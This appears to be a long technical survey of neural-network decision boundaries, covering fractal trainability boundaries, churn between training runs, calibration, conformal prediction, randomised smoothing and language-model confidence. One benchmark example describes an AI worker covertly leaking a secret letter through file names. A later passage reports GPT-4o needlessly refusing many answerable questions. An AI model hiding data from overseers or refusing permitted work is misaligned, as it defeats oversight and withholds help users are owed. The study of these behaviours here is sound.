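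With three equally spaced classes, the sensitivity peaks on some stretches of the boundary and dips on others. Where two classes tie, each has probability a and the third has 1 − 2a. Far from the third class, a is close to 1/2 and the sensitivity peaks on the boundary. Near the point where all three meet, a is close to 1/3 and the sensitivity is lower on the boundary than just beside it. The peak becomes a dip when a falls below about 0.379.

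For example, at a boundary point with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, the sensitivity is proportional to 0.35. A step towards the first class might change the probabilities to 0.53, 0.19 and 0.28, which raises that figure to about 0.38. The first class is now nearly tied with the other two combined, so a small change in the input changes its probability more.

The slope of the score also depends on the loss. With two classes and cross-entropy, the best score before conversion to a probability is αr, which has the same slope everywhere. With squared error, the best score is tanh(αr/2), which is steepest at the boundary. Both scores produce the same labels.

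These proofs assume idealised classes and perfect training. Panahi and colleagues also trained networks with four hidden units, and in the three-class case the measured exponents had a correlation of 0.995 with the theoretical values. Hidden-layer sensitivity is less reliably linked to the boundary. On a task with two interleaved half-moons, 19% of test points had higher hidden-layer sensitivity than their nearest point on the boundary. Adding terms to the loss reduced this share to 0.1%.

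High sensitivity alone therefore doesn't show where a boundary is. But a network does need some stretching to represent fine detail. To give different, confident labels to two points 0.001 apart, it has to magnify the gap between them roughly a thousandfold.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model can classify a new input from labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Gradient descent shapes the resulting decision boundary only indirectly, through the model's earlier training.

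Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave models pairs of numbers, each with one of two labels, then asked for the label at each of 2,500 points on a grid. With 128 examples, all the models they compared, including GPT-4o, produced fragmented regions, even when a straight line could separate the classes. More examples raised accuracy but didn't make the regions smooth. The boundary also moved when Zhao and colleagues shuffled 32 examples, renamed the labels or stored the weights less precisely.

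The architecture does not make the fragments unavoidable. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on tasks with straight edges, its boundaries were also smoother on tasks with curved edges or more labels. They also trained small transformers from scratch on classification tasks, and these learned smooth boundaries.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent model that Anthropic has since replaced, in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They gave it 60 labelled points for each of twenty two-dimensional classification tasks, such as spirals and checkerboards, and asked it to label a 20 × 20 grid without using tools. Its answers agreed with simple distance-based methods, such as nearest neighbours, on up to 91.6% of the grid. These methods often draw jagged boundaries when examples are few or noisy, so a jagged boundary doesn't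 necessarily mean that a model is answering at random.

The resemblance disappeared with more input columns. On 31 standard data sets, the model's accuracy fell as Garnelo and Czarnecki added columns, while the accuracy of eight ordinary methods held steady or improved. With about 16 columns or more, the model did no better on most data sets than always choosing the most common label. Its accuracy also fell when they expanded the two-column tasks to as many as 64 columns, each a mixture of the original two, although this doesn't make the true boundary more complex. None of 252 versions of standard classifiers agreed with the model on more than 64.8% of its higher-dimensional predictions. With tools, a model could avoid the problem by writing a program that fits a classifier.

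Lee and colleagues split trained networks into smaller components and checked whether inputs near the decision boundary kept their labels. The labels mostly stayed the same for language models trained as classifiers, but often changed for image models.

### What learned boundaries reveal about true ones

At small enough scales, a finite ReLU network's boundary has an uncertainty exponent of 1, as a smooth boundary does, even if the network was trained on the fractal basins of Newton's method. These measurements of learned boundaries therefore can't show whether natural categories have simple or fractal edges.

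The distances are more informative, because interpreting them doesn't require a complete map of the true boundary. People can't see a change of length 0.25 in a typical photograph, so the true label stays the same if it is the one people would give. Yet changes that small made the ordinary ResNet-50 mislabel 98 of the 100 images. Its boundary is therefore in the wrong place near almost all of them, which strongly supports the view that training misplaces edges. Adversarial training moved the boundary several times farther away with the same architecture and the same original photographs, so those photographs alone don't determine where it goes.

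The region counts show that trained networks leave most of their possible complexity unused, but they don't show that classifying photographs requires more complexity than the networks use. Researchers could test whether a learned boundary is too coarse or just in the wrong place by making the same measurements on networks trained to predict basins of attraction. For those networks, a computer can find the true label on either side of almost any piece of the learned boundary.

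## Do two training runs draw the same edge?

The training data alone don't determine where a network's edge lies, and even the data and the training method together may not. Two runs that start in different basins of attraction in parameter space end at different weights. How often this happens depends on how finely the basins are mixed, and it matters to the extent that the different weights give inputs different labels.

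### Maps of starting weights and training settings

Kolen and Pollack (1990), in *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, trained networks with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and nine weights. They varied the starting values of two weights over a 200 × 200 grid, kept the starting values of the other seven fixed, and trained a network from each of the 40,000 starting points. One task was OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. A map of training times looked smooth. But when they coloured each starting point by the signs of the final weights, the central area broke up into 37 kinds of network with swirling borders between them. New borders kept appearing as they zoomed in, down to a spacing of 0.000016.

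They attributed these fractal-like borders to three things that training has in common with Newton's method: several competing solutions, steps of finite size, and a nonlinear update rule. The size of the starting weights also affected how often training failed. On a slightly harder task, few runs failed if the weights started between −0.5 and 0.5, but with ranges of ±2 to ±4, between 5% and 50% failed even after 50,000 passes through the data.

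Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped training settings instead. The network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights, and trained on random data with a separate learning rate for each layer. All runs started from the same weights. Each point in a picture represents one pair of learning rates, coloured by whether training converged or diverged. For each version of the experiment, Sohl-Dickstein made about 50 pictures of 4,096 × 4,096 points, each at twice the magnification of the last, and took the median of their box dimensions. The last column of the table gives the corresponding extra precision in the settings.

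| Version of the experiment | Dimension of the boundary | Extra precision for a tenfold cut in uncertain settings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear units | 1.17 | 16 times |
| ReLU units | 1.20 | 18 times |
| tanh units, a single training example | 1.41 | 50 times |
| tanh units, random batches of 16 examples | 1.55 | 170 times |
| tanh units, all examples at each step | 1.66 | 870 times |
| tanh units, varying one learning rate and the average starting weight | 1.98 | 10^50 times |

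The boundary had fine structure over more than ten orders of magnitude in every version. But Sohl-Dickstein picked the regions by hand and acknowledges that other parts of the boundary are not fractal. For instance, if the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the second layer learns, and training amounts to linear regression, whose behaviour follows a known formula.

An engineer can avoid the boundary by choosing lower learning rates. But Sohl-Dickstein points out that training is usually fastest very close to it, so a search for the best settings tends to lead there.

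Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the experiment with a small transformer that predicts the next character in Shakespeare. It had 95,973 weights, with one learning rate for its attention layers and another for the rest. Torkamandi also used a stricter test of convergence, requiring a large and steady fall in loss, whereas Sohl-Dickstein required only that the loss end below its starting value. The boundary's dimension ranged from 1.54 to 1.98, depending on the region. Values near 2 are weaker evidence of a fractal than they seem, because a picture of random noise would also have a dimension of about 2.

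### How a simple loss produces a fractal

A network isn't necessary for this effect. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, found it in a loss with one adjustable number, x:

f(x) = x² + ε cos(2πx/λ).

This is a smooth bowl with ripples of height ε and wavelength λ. Without the ripples, a step with learning rate s multiplies x by 1 − 2s. Training then converges for s between 0 and 1 and diverges for s above 1, so the boundary is the single point s = 1.

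With ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the ripples add a push of up to about 12.6s at each step, and the push can reverse direction when x changes by only 0.05. If s is below 1, x stays bounded because the pull of the bowl eventually exceeds any push. If s is above 1, x escapes to infinity unless the pushes happen to keep it near the centre. A tiny change in s moves x slightly, which changes the next push and moves x further, and so on. Liu started from x = 1, divided the learning rates from 0 to 1.5 into as many as 2^32 intervals, and counted those whose two ends had different outcomes. The count grew as the 0.996th power of the number of intervals. This exponent measures the boundary's dimension, which can be at most 1 on a line, so the boundary is about as dense as it can be.

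The dimension depends only on the ratio ε/λ², which Liu calls the roughness. Measuring x in units b times as large divides λ by b and ε by b², and this leaves both the ratio and the learning rates at the boundary unchanged. The second derivative of the loss is

2 − (4π²ε/λ²) cos(2πx/λ),

which becomes negative somewhere once ε/λ² exceeds 1/(2π²), or about 0.05. Above that value the loss is no longer convex, meaning that the curve bends downwards in places. Liu found that the boundary's dimension was zero below this threshold and rose sharply near it. The ratio in the example above is 20. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a similar mechanism could explain Sohl-Dickstein's pictures, though the bowl doesn't prove that it does.

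Liang and Montúfar have a proof for a model that is closer to a network, because it multiplies its weights together. In the simplest case it has two weights, u and v, and the loss is

(uv − 1)²/2.

Every pair with uv = 1 is a solution, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). For almost any start, there is a known largest learning rate that works, which is about 0.438 for u = 3 and v = 1. For a fixed learning rate, the starts that converge form a region with a smooth edge, apart from a set of zero area. Yet close to that edge, an arbitrarily small change in the start can lead to a solution with arbitrarily large weights.

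Engineers often add a penalty on large weights to make training more stable. Here the penalty leaves only two solutions but makes the edge of the region fractal. Liang and Montúfar estimated the edge's dimension at 1.249 after removing some symmetries. Each training step folds part of the parameter space over itself three times and maps the edge onto itself, so the edge consists of three smaller copies of itself. If the learning rate is small enough, training always converges to the nearer solution.

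### Riddled basins in training

Greater precision still makes the outcome more predictable with the fractal boundaries in these experiments. But Ly and Gong (2025) argue in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* that training often has riddled basins, which have pieces of other basins everywhere inside them, so extra precision doesn't help.

They began by training a network of two tanh neurons, with four weights in all, to fit eight random points. If the two neurons start with identical weights, they get identical gradients and stay identical. The settings with identical neurons form a plane, and training that starts on this plane never leaves it. At a learning rate of 2.7, the weights move chaotically within the plane instead of settling down.

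If the neurons start out slightly different, the difference shrinks by about 2% per step on average, so many runs converge to the plane. But over 32 steps the difference grows in 28.9% of cases, and over 512 steps it grows in 0.7%. A run with enough of these periods of growth moves away from the plane, then diverges or ends on another plane, where the neurons have opposite weights. Because the motion is chaotic, starting points that lead to such an exit lie close to every part of the attractor and leave holes throughout its basin.

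Ly and Gong ran training from 10,000 pairs of nearly identical starting weights at each of many separations and measured the share of pairs that ended in different places. The uncertainty exponent was 0.080, so halving that share requires starting weights about 5,800 times as precise. The exponent can be slightly above zero even in a riddled basin, because the holes around a typical start may take up a smaller share of smaller neighbourhoods. The riddling also depended on the learning rate, with none at 0.1 and a mixture of riddled and solid areas at 1.

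Ly and Gong then trained about 500,000 networks of several designs on images and text. Their main example is VGG-12, a 12-layer image network, cut down to 12,036 weights. They trained it to classify MNIST digits with half the training labels wrong, but it still averaged 97.6% accuracy on test images. During training, some neurons in the last hidden layer shrink to nothing, and Ly and Gong defined a run's destination by which neurons vanished. A grid of 255 × 255 starting points led to 1,772 different destinations.

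In a small region of this grid, the uncertainty exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 across ten powers of ten. Changing the last binary digit of a starting weight, the smallest change a computer can store, changed the destination in about 48% of cases, although repeating a run exactly gives an identical network. The exponent was the same on ordinary processors with every step fixed in advance, so the random rounding differences that graphics processors introduce can't be the cause.

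These results show that training can be extremely sensitive to small differences, but they don't establish that the basins of deep networks are riddled. In a run of about 14,000 steps, a difference of 10^(−16) that doubled only once every 100 steps would reach full size after about 5,300 steps. The outcome would then depend very little on how close the starts had been, whether the basins were riddled or had ordinary fractal boundaries of nearly full dimension. Ly and Gong describe riddling in deep networks as a candidate explanation. Under either explanation, anyone trying to repeat a run would face the same sensitivity at any precision a computer can offer.

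### Different weights, same labels

Each trained ReLU network still has a boundary made of finitely many flat pieces, so the learned boundary in input space is not fractal. Two runs can also end at different weights and have the same boundary. A layer of 100 hidden units can be reordered in about 10^158 ways without changing the network's output, as long as the connections move with the units. With tanh units, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the output unchanged. If the two-weight model labels an input x by whether uvx is greater than 0.5, every solution with uv = 1 puts the boundary at x = 0.5. It may be unpredictable whether training reaches (2, 0.5) or (10, 0.1), but the classifier is the same. Likewise, every network that Kolen and Pollack successfully trained on OR gives the same labels to the four possible inputs.

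Ly and Gong therefore also measured churn, the share of inputs on which two trained networks give different labels. For the main VGG-12 example, churn stayed near 2.9% however close the starting weights were. That is far below the 48% of runs that changed destination, so most of the difference between destinations does not affect the labels.

But 2.9% is a lot for networks this accurate. When two networks disagree about an input, at least one of them must be wrong, so churn can't exceed the sum of their error rates. For two networks that each mislabel 2.4% of inputs, that limit is 4.8%, and a churn of 2.9% is more than half of it. Churn can also reveal misplaced edges without true labels, because the two networks' average error rate must be at least half their churn. Low churn doesn't show that the edges are correct, because networks that agree can make the same mistakes.

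Training became reproducible again at smaller learning rates. With correct training labels, VGG-12 had a churn of about 3.5% at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.4% at 0.001. Ly and Gong also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Churn averaged 27% at a nearly optimal learning rate and 0.1% at a rate 500 times smaller. A churn of 27% means that the networks mislabelled at least 13.5% of the reviews on average, so some of these runs may have gone badly wrong.

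In most of the configurations Ly and Gong tested, the learning rate that gave the best performance also gave poor reproducibility. VGG-12 with correct labels was an exception. Lowering the learning rate reliably makes runs agree, but it often makes the networks perform worse. Ly and Gong suggest that removing symmetries between neurons could be another way to make runs agree.

### Where the runs disagree

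Churn measures how many inputs fall between two learned edges. If both edges lie within a distance δ of the true one everywhere, the networks can disagree only about inputs within δ of the true edge. When the true edge runs through a wide gap in the data, there may be hardly any such inputs, even if the learned edges differ. Newton's basins have many inputs this close to the edge, and halving δ reduces their share by only about a third.

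A simple model shows how quickly disagreement between runs can fall. Suppose a network labels an input "cat" when its score is positive, and the score varies from run to run along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the average score is 0, two runs disagree half the time. They disagree 27% of the time at an average score of 1, 4% at 2, and 0.3% at 3.

Whether two runs give an input the same label depends on how large its score is compared with how much that score varies between runs. The distance to the nearest edge can be a poor guide to this. Nearly all the photographs that Paiton and colleagues tested lay very close to an ordinary network's edge, yet two networks with the accuracy typical for such photographs can disagree on only a small share of them. Most photographs must therefore have an edge close by in some direction in every run and still get the same label each time.

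Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues compared whole regions instead of single inputs in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). They picked three CIFAR-10 photographs at random, took the plane that passes through all three, and labelled 2,500 points on it with each network. They repeated this for 500 sets of three. The table shows how often two training runs of the same network design disagreed after ordinary gradient descent on random batches. The last column is twice the test error, which is the most that two such networks could disagree on real test photographs.

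| Network | Disagreement in the planes | Test accuracy | Largest possible disagreement on test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16.3% | 95.3% | 9.4% |
| VGG-19 | 19.1% | 93.1% | 13.7% |
| Vision transformer | 24.9% | 75.5% | 49.0% |
| MLP-Mixer | 33.5% | 82.0% | 35.9% |

For the two most accurate networks, the runs disagreed more in the planes than their accuracy would allow on test photographs. The points between photographs are blends of two or three images, and most have no agreed label. The examples constrain the edges where there are data and constrain them less in between. Far from the data, the regions became simple again. When Somepalli and colleagues shuffled the pixels of photographs, each network assigned nearly all the shuffled images to one or two classes.

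The choice of architecture changed the decision regions more than a new random start did. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-18 and VGG-19, had similar regions, while vision transformers had clearly different ones. Wider convolutional networks were more reproducible. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, also improved reproducibility, reducing ResNet-18's disagreement between runs from 16.3% to 12.8%.

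Decision regions were least reproducible in networks with barely enough weights to fit their training data. Somepalli and colleagues gave a fifth of the training photographs wrong labels and varied the width of ResNet-18, whose standard width is 64. At a width of about 10, the decision regions broke into many small fragments that differed from run to run, and test error peaked. Much narrower or wider networks had smoother and more reproducible regions.

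Most of the fragments were unnecessary for fitting the data, even the photographs with wrong labels. The widest networks fitted almost all of those labels too, with far fewer fragments. The regions around the mislabelled photographs also grew as the networks got wider. Those photographs lay just inside an edge at a width of 10 and in the middle of their regions at 64. An intricate learned edge may be an accident of one run, so it is poor evidence that the true edge is intricate.

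### People whose labels depend on the run

Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when equally good models make different predictions for the same person. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) treats this as the same phenomenon that industry calls churn, where a replacement model that is no more accurate can disrupt systems built around the old one.

The average hides how unevenly this uncertainty falls on people. Suppose that a share p of possible training runs would label a person "high risk". Two runs then disagree about that person with probability

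2p(1 − p),

which is at most 1/2. A churn of 5% therefore means that at least 10% of people have a label that depends on the run. In the most concentrated case, the model is effectively tossing a coin for 100 people out of 1,000 and giving the other 900 the same answer every time. Overall accuracy reveals nothing about this, because the errors can move from one person to another while their number stays the same.

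*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that small changes in how medical models were trained changed the predictions for individual patients, even though the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable. A doctor using one of these models could not tell from its accuracy which patients would have got a different prediction from another model.

Besides the random start, chance in the labels can also make training runs disagree. If a patient has a 30% chance of a complication, the data record only whether it happened. The outcome could have been different, and the fitted edge would then have moved. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) studies this effect by redrawing the labels. In one small example, four points changed sides of the decision boundary between draws.

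The choice of training examples also matters. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compared collections of 200 good models, including decision trees and neural networks. Some collections varied only the models' settings, while others also trained each model on a random sample of the data. Varying the data revealed more people on whom good models disagree, so a check that changes only the random start can miss some of them.

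*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) proposes a measure, "local discrepancy", that connects this disagreement with the edge. To compute it, small random changes are made to a person's data, and the measure is how often good models' answers for the changed data differ from a reference model's answer for the original. Local discrepancy can be high even when all the models agree about the person, if their edges are close to that person's data but in different places.

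A common remedy is to average several models, but it works only against the kinds of variation that the average covers. Let the score's variance from the choice of data be D and its variance from the random start be S. If M networks train on the same data, the variance of their average score is roughly

D + S/M.

If D and S are both 1, averaging ten networks reduces the total from 2 to 1.1, and adding more networks can't bring it below 1. Bagging trains each model on a different random resample of the data, so the average depends less on any particular example.

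*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found this pattern in experiments. Bagging reduced the churn between models trained on different samples in every repetition, but averaging networks with different random starts did not reduce it consistently. Lower churn doesn't guarantee fewer errors, because bagged models can all learn the same misleading association, such as linking blue backgrounds with ships.

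## Can a classifier tell when an input lies near an edge?

An average of several networks still gives every input a label, even when the networks disagree. A classifier can instead withhold a label and pass the input to a person or a slower method. This helps only if its output indicates when an input is near an edge. The right next step also depends on why the label is uncertain.

### Three reasons for doubt

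The label may be ambiguous. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes words with several meanings, such as "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, from vague words such as "tall", which have one meaning but no exact limit. An input can also leave out something that the label depends on. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains text tasks in which the true probability of every label is known. In one, an AI worker leaks a secret letter half the time by putting it at a fixed place in a file name. If the letter there matches the secret, the probability of a leak is 26/27, or 96%, because one in 26 files without a leak would match by chance. If an auditor knows only that the secret is one of eight letters, and the letter in the file name is among them, chance matches are eight times as common and the probability drops to 26/34, or 76%.

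More files of this kind would let a classifier estimate the 76% figure more precisely, but only learning the secret letter would change the figure itself. *JUCAL* (2026) explains that more examples don't reduce this kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, but measuring another feature can.

A second possibility is that the input has a definite label but there are too few examples to show where the edge is. More data usually fixes this. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that in some cases no amount of data from the usual source helps, but a single observation of another kind does. For instance, if every ship in the training photographs has a blue background and no truck does, one photograph of a truck by the sea helps more than any number of photographs like those already in the training set.

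Finally, the edge may have detail finer than the classifier can resolve. More data alone won't fix this if the network is too small or gradient descent misses the detail. *Position*, a 2025 paper on uncertainty in language models, describes a dispute about whether to call this kind of uncertainty irreducible. One side calls all the uncertainty that remains under the chosen type of model irreducible, while the other objects that a more complex model could remove some of it. Newton's basins support the objection, because every starting point that isn't on the edge has a definite label that a computer can find.

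All three can lead a network to output a probability of 50%. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025) that nothing computed from the predicted probabilities alone can distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. A prediction of 50% is correct for a fair coin toss, but when the input is a starting point in one of two basins, it means only that the network hasn't determined which one.

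### Why good calibration can hide bad confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should correctly label 90% of the inputs to which it assigns 90% confidence. The usual test groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 inputs, all with 90% confidence. It labels all 800 inputs far from the edge correctly, but only 100 of the 200 near it. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it is right only half the time near the edge.

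Dai and colleagues give a more extreme example. In their simulated peer-review task, 24.1% of papers are accepted, so a classifier that gives every paper a 24.1% chance of acceptance is perfectly calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish strong papers from weak ones.

Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within many groups of inputs as well as overall. Testing for it would reveal the problem in the first example if "near the edge" were one of the groups, but forming that group requires knowing where the true edge is. The test is also unreliable on small samples. When Dai and colleagues applied it to the true probabilities, which are perfectly calibrated by definition, they measured some error at every sample size they tried.

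### When to refuse

In 1957 C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition, studied classifiers that can refuse to answer. Chow's rule sets the threshold by the costs. If a wrong answer costs 10 and a refusal costs 1, answering with a probability p of being right costs 10(1 − p) on average, which is less than 1 only if p is above 0.9. In general, the classifier should refuse when its highest class probability is below

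1 − (cost of a refusal)/(cost of an error).

The rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct for each input. With the 1,000 inputs above, a threshold just below 90% accepts them all, and a threshold just over 90% refuses them all.

A selective classifier often ranks inputs by a confidence score and answers a chosen share of them, starting from the top. This share is its coverage, and its accuracy is measured only on the inputs it answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares this accuracy with that of a perfect ranking, which puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. For a classifier with accuracy a, the perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy up to a coverage of a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. With this ranking, a classifier that is right 90% of the time would need to refuse only 10% of inputs to avoid every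 error.

Recalibration does little to bring a classifier closer to this ideal. Turning every 90% into 80% and every 70% into 60% keeps the ranking the same, so the classifier refuses the same inputs at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, a common method that divides the scores by one number, can reorder inputs slightly when there are more than two labels. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on photographs, it improved calibration but left the gap to the perfect ranking almost unchanged. Averaging five networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order of the inputs.

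They also tested Gemma 3, a language model, on multiple-choice exam questions. Averaged over all levels of coverage, accuracy was 10.7 percentage points below that of a perfect ranking for the version with 4 billion weights and 8.2 points below for the version with 12 billion. The smaller model's gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of questions and 31.6 points on the noisiest. Part of the 31.6-point gap is unavoidable, because a perfect ranking would have to predict which guesses on ambiguous questions are right.

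### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of refusing to classify an input. Suppose someone wants the set to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time and has 999 labelled examples that the network didn't train on. For each example, they compute 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct label, then sort the results from smallest to largest. If the 900th is 0.7, the set for a new input contains every label to which the network assigns a probability of at least 0.3. The set usually contains one label far from an edge, but may contain two near an edge, or three where the basins of Newton's method for z³ = 1 meet.

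Unlike Chow's rule, this works even if the network's probabilities are poor. It assumes only that the new inputs come from the same source as the 999 examples. But the 90% is an average over inputs. If 5% of inputs lie near an edge, the sets could contain the correct label for only 14% of them and 94% of the rest, and still average 90%. No method can guarantee useful coverage at every individual input without further assumptions, because we can't be certain about the labels in a small region where a finite sample has no examples.

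### Disagreement as a signal

An ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, provides information that a single probability doesn't. Suppose ten networks give an average probability of 50%. If each network outputs 50%, the usual interpretation is that the label is ambiguous. If five output 0% and five output 100%, the usual interpretation is that the data don't determine where the edge is. The standard measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This difference is 0 in the first case and log 2, or 0.69, in the second.

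This interpretation assumes that the networks make different mistakes where training data are sparse. If they all miss the same small patch of another basin, they will agree on the wrong answer. Disagreement can also be a false alarm. One question in the tests by Tomov and colleagues asks for one essential component of the fire triangle, and "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" are all correct. If each of three models assigns all its probability to a different one of these answers, they disagree as much as possible, yet their average is close to the true distribution of answers.

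For text, disagreement between models picks out borderline cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the labels that 13 language models gave to the same texts and found that the models disagreed much more on texts that also divided human coders. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the coding instructions, not to errors by particular models.

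### Randomised smoothing

Distance to the learned edge is a poor guide to which photographs a classifier should refuse to label. Paiton and colleagues found that nearly all the correctly labelled images they tested lay very close to an ordinary network's edge, so a rule that refused images this close would refuse nearly all of them.

Bell and colleagues measured how much random noise they could add to an image before fewer than 70% of the noisy copies kept its label. A thin spike of another class close to the image barely affects this noise level, because few noisy copies land in it. The level was much lower for adversarial images than for natural ones, so it can help detect adversarial images.

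Randomised smoothing uses the same idea to build a new classifier from any classifier f. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) label an input x by making many copies of it and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy. They then run f on the copies and output the most common label.

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change to x shorter than

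R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula follows from a limit on how fast the vote can change. When x moves a distance r, Φ⁻¹ of any label's vote share changes by at most r/σ. The winner's value can fall by r/σ while the runner-up's rises by r/σ, so a lead of 2.56 can't disappear before r reaches 1.28σ, or 0.64. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius follows from the vote shares alone. The bound is reached when the edge is flat, because smoothing doesn't move a flat edge.

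A computer has to estimate the vote from a finite number of copies, and the procedure abstains if the result isn't statistically clear, as *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5.

The guarantee is only that the label stays the same, so the label can still be wrong. If the true edge passes within the certified radius of a starting point in Newton's basins, the smoothed classifier must mislabel some points inside that radius.

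### What smoothing removes

The smoothed edge can't be fractal, even if the edge of f is. Averaging f's answers under a bell curve has the same effect as noise in the inputs, so each label's vote share changes smoothly with x. Each share is also analytic, meaning a power series describes it near every point. The smoothed edge lies where the two largest shares tie. Unless two analytic functions are equal everywhere, they tie only on smooth pieces of dimension at most n − 1, for n input variables.

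Smoothing can erase small regions. In the plane, when a disc of radius r is surrounded by one other label, the disc's label loses the vote even at the centre once σ exceeds 0.85r. With more inputs this happens at a smaller σ, because the noise moves a copy by a total distance of about σ√n, where n is the number of inputs. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) calculated when a bounded region vanishes, and its figures match a ball of radius 1, which vanishes at σ = 0.651 with 3 inputs and at σ = 0.141 with 50. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, the same calculation gives about 0.018.

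Stripes, by contrast, remain in an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, but they can become too faint to detect in practice. If two labels alternate in stripes of width σ, the correct label wins at the middle of each stripe with only 50.5% of the vote. If the stripes are half as wide, its lead shrinks to about 3 votes in a billion, and detecting it would take roughly 10^17 noisy copies.

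More noise also lowered accuracy on natural images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained were right 67% of the time with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. But more noise allowed guarantees over longer distances. With σ = 0.25, 49% of images were classified correctly with a guarantee that no change shorter than 0.5 could alter the label. With σ = 1, 12% were classified correctly with a guarantee up to a distance of 3.

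The loss of accuracy isn't equal across classes. In an example from *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) with σ = 0.12, accuracy was 67% for cats, the worst class, and 92% for the best class. The paper cites the explanation that cats more often lie in bounded regions, which shrink as the noise increases, while the open regions around them expand.

### Language models on borderline cases

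A language model's confidence can be estimated from the probabilities it gives to words, how much its answers vary, or a figure it states when asked. Semantic entropy, a measure of variation, groups repeated answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. Tomov and colleagues tested how well such measures rank questions by how far a model's predictions are from the true distribution of answers. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When each question had one correct answer, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 across six models, and disagreement among three models scored 0.85 to 0.87. On questions with several correct answers, semantic entropy scored 0.52 to 0.59 and disagreement scored 0.50 to 0.51. Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distributions from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer, which is an approximation, though other text collections gave similar results.

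In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) separated the causes of doubt by writing 539 questions in three versions. One version had a single answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one left out information needed to answer. They then measured how well each method chose which answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The table shows averages over five models from 2024 and 2025.

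| Source of confidence | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer, with underspecified questions mixed in | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure the model states | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

Stated confidence was among the best methods when ignorance was the only cause of doubt, but the worst of all 16 when several answers were valid. The best method therefore depends on the cause of the doubt, which the score doesn't show.

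A model can also make poor use of an informative confidence score. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. It answered 63.7% correctly. After recalibration, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, and a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time. When GPT-4o was given the option of not answering, it declined 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%.

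A perfect ranking would have made every remaining answer correct. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two equally wide bell curves, answering only the most confident 43.4% would have given about 94% accuracy. GPT-4o's refusals depended only loosely on its confidence. It was as likely to refuse as to answer at 77% confidence, and a 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of refusal by only about 12 points. The prompt also said, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option, which may have caused needless refusals.

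Newer models still give inaccurate probabilities for individual cases. Dai and colleagues tested 16 models from 2026 and measured the average extra loss from using a model's probabilities instead of the true ones. On the peer review task, Jev, a model built to output probabilities, had an extra loss of 0.248 with no labelled examples in the prompt and 0.203 with 50. GPT-5.6 Luna's extra loss rose from 0.199 to 0.411 with the same change. If the true probability were always 50%, an extra loss of 0.199 would correspond to reporting 79%, and 0.411 to reporting 87%.

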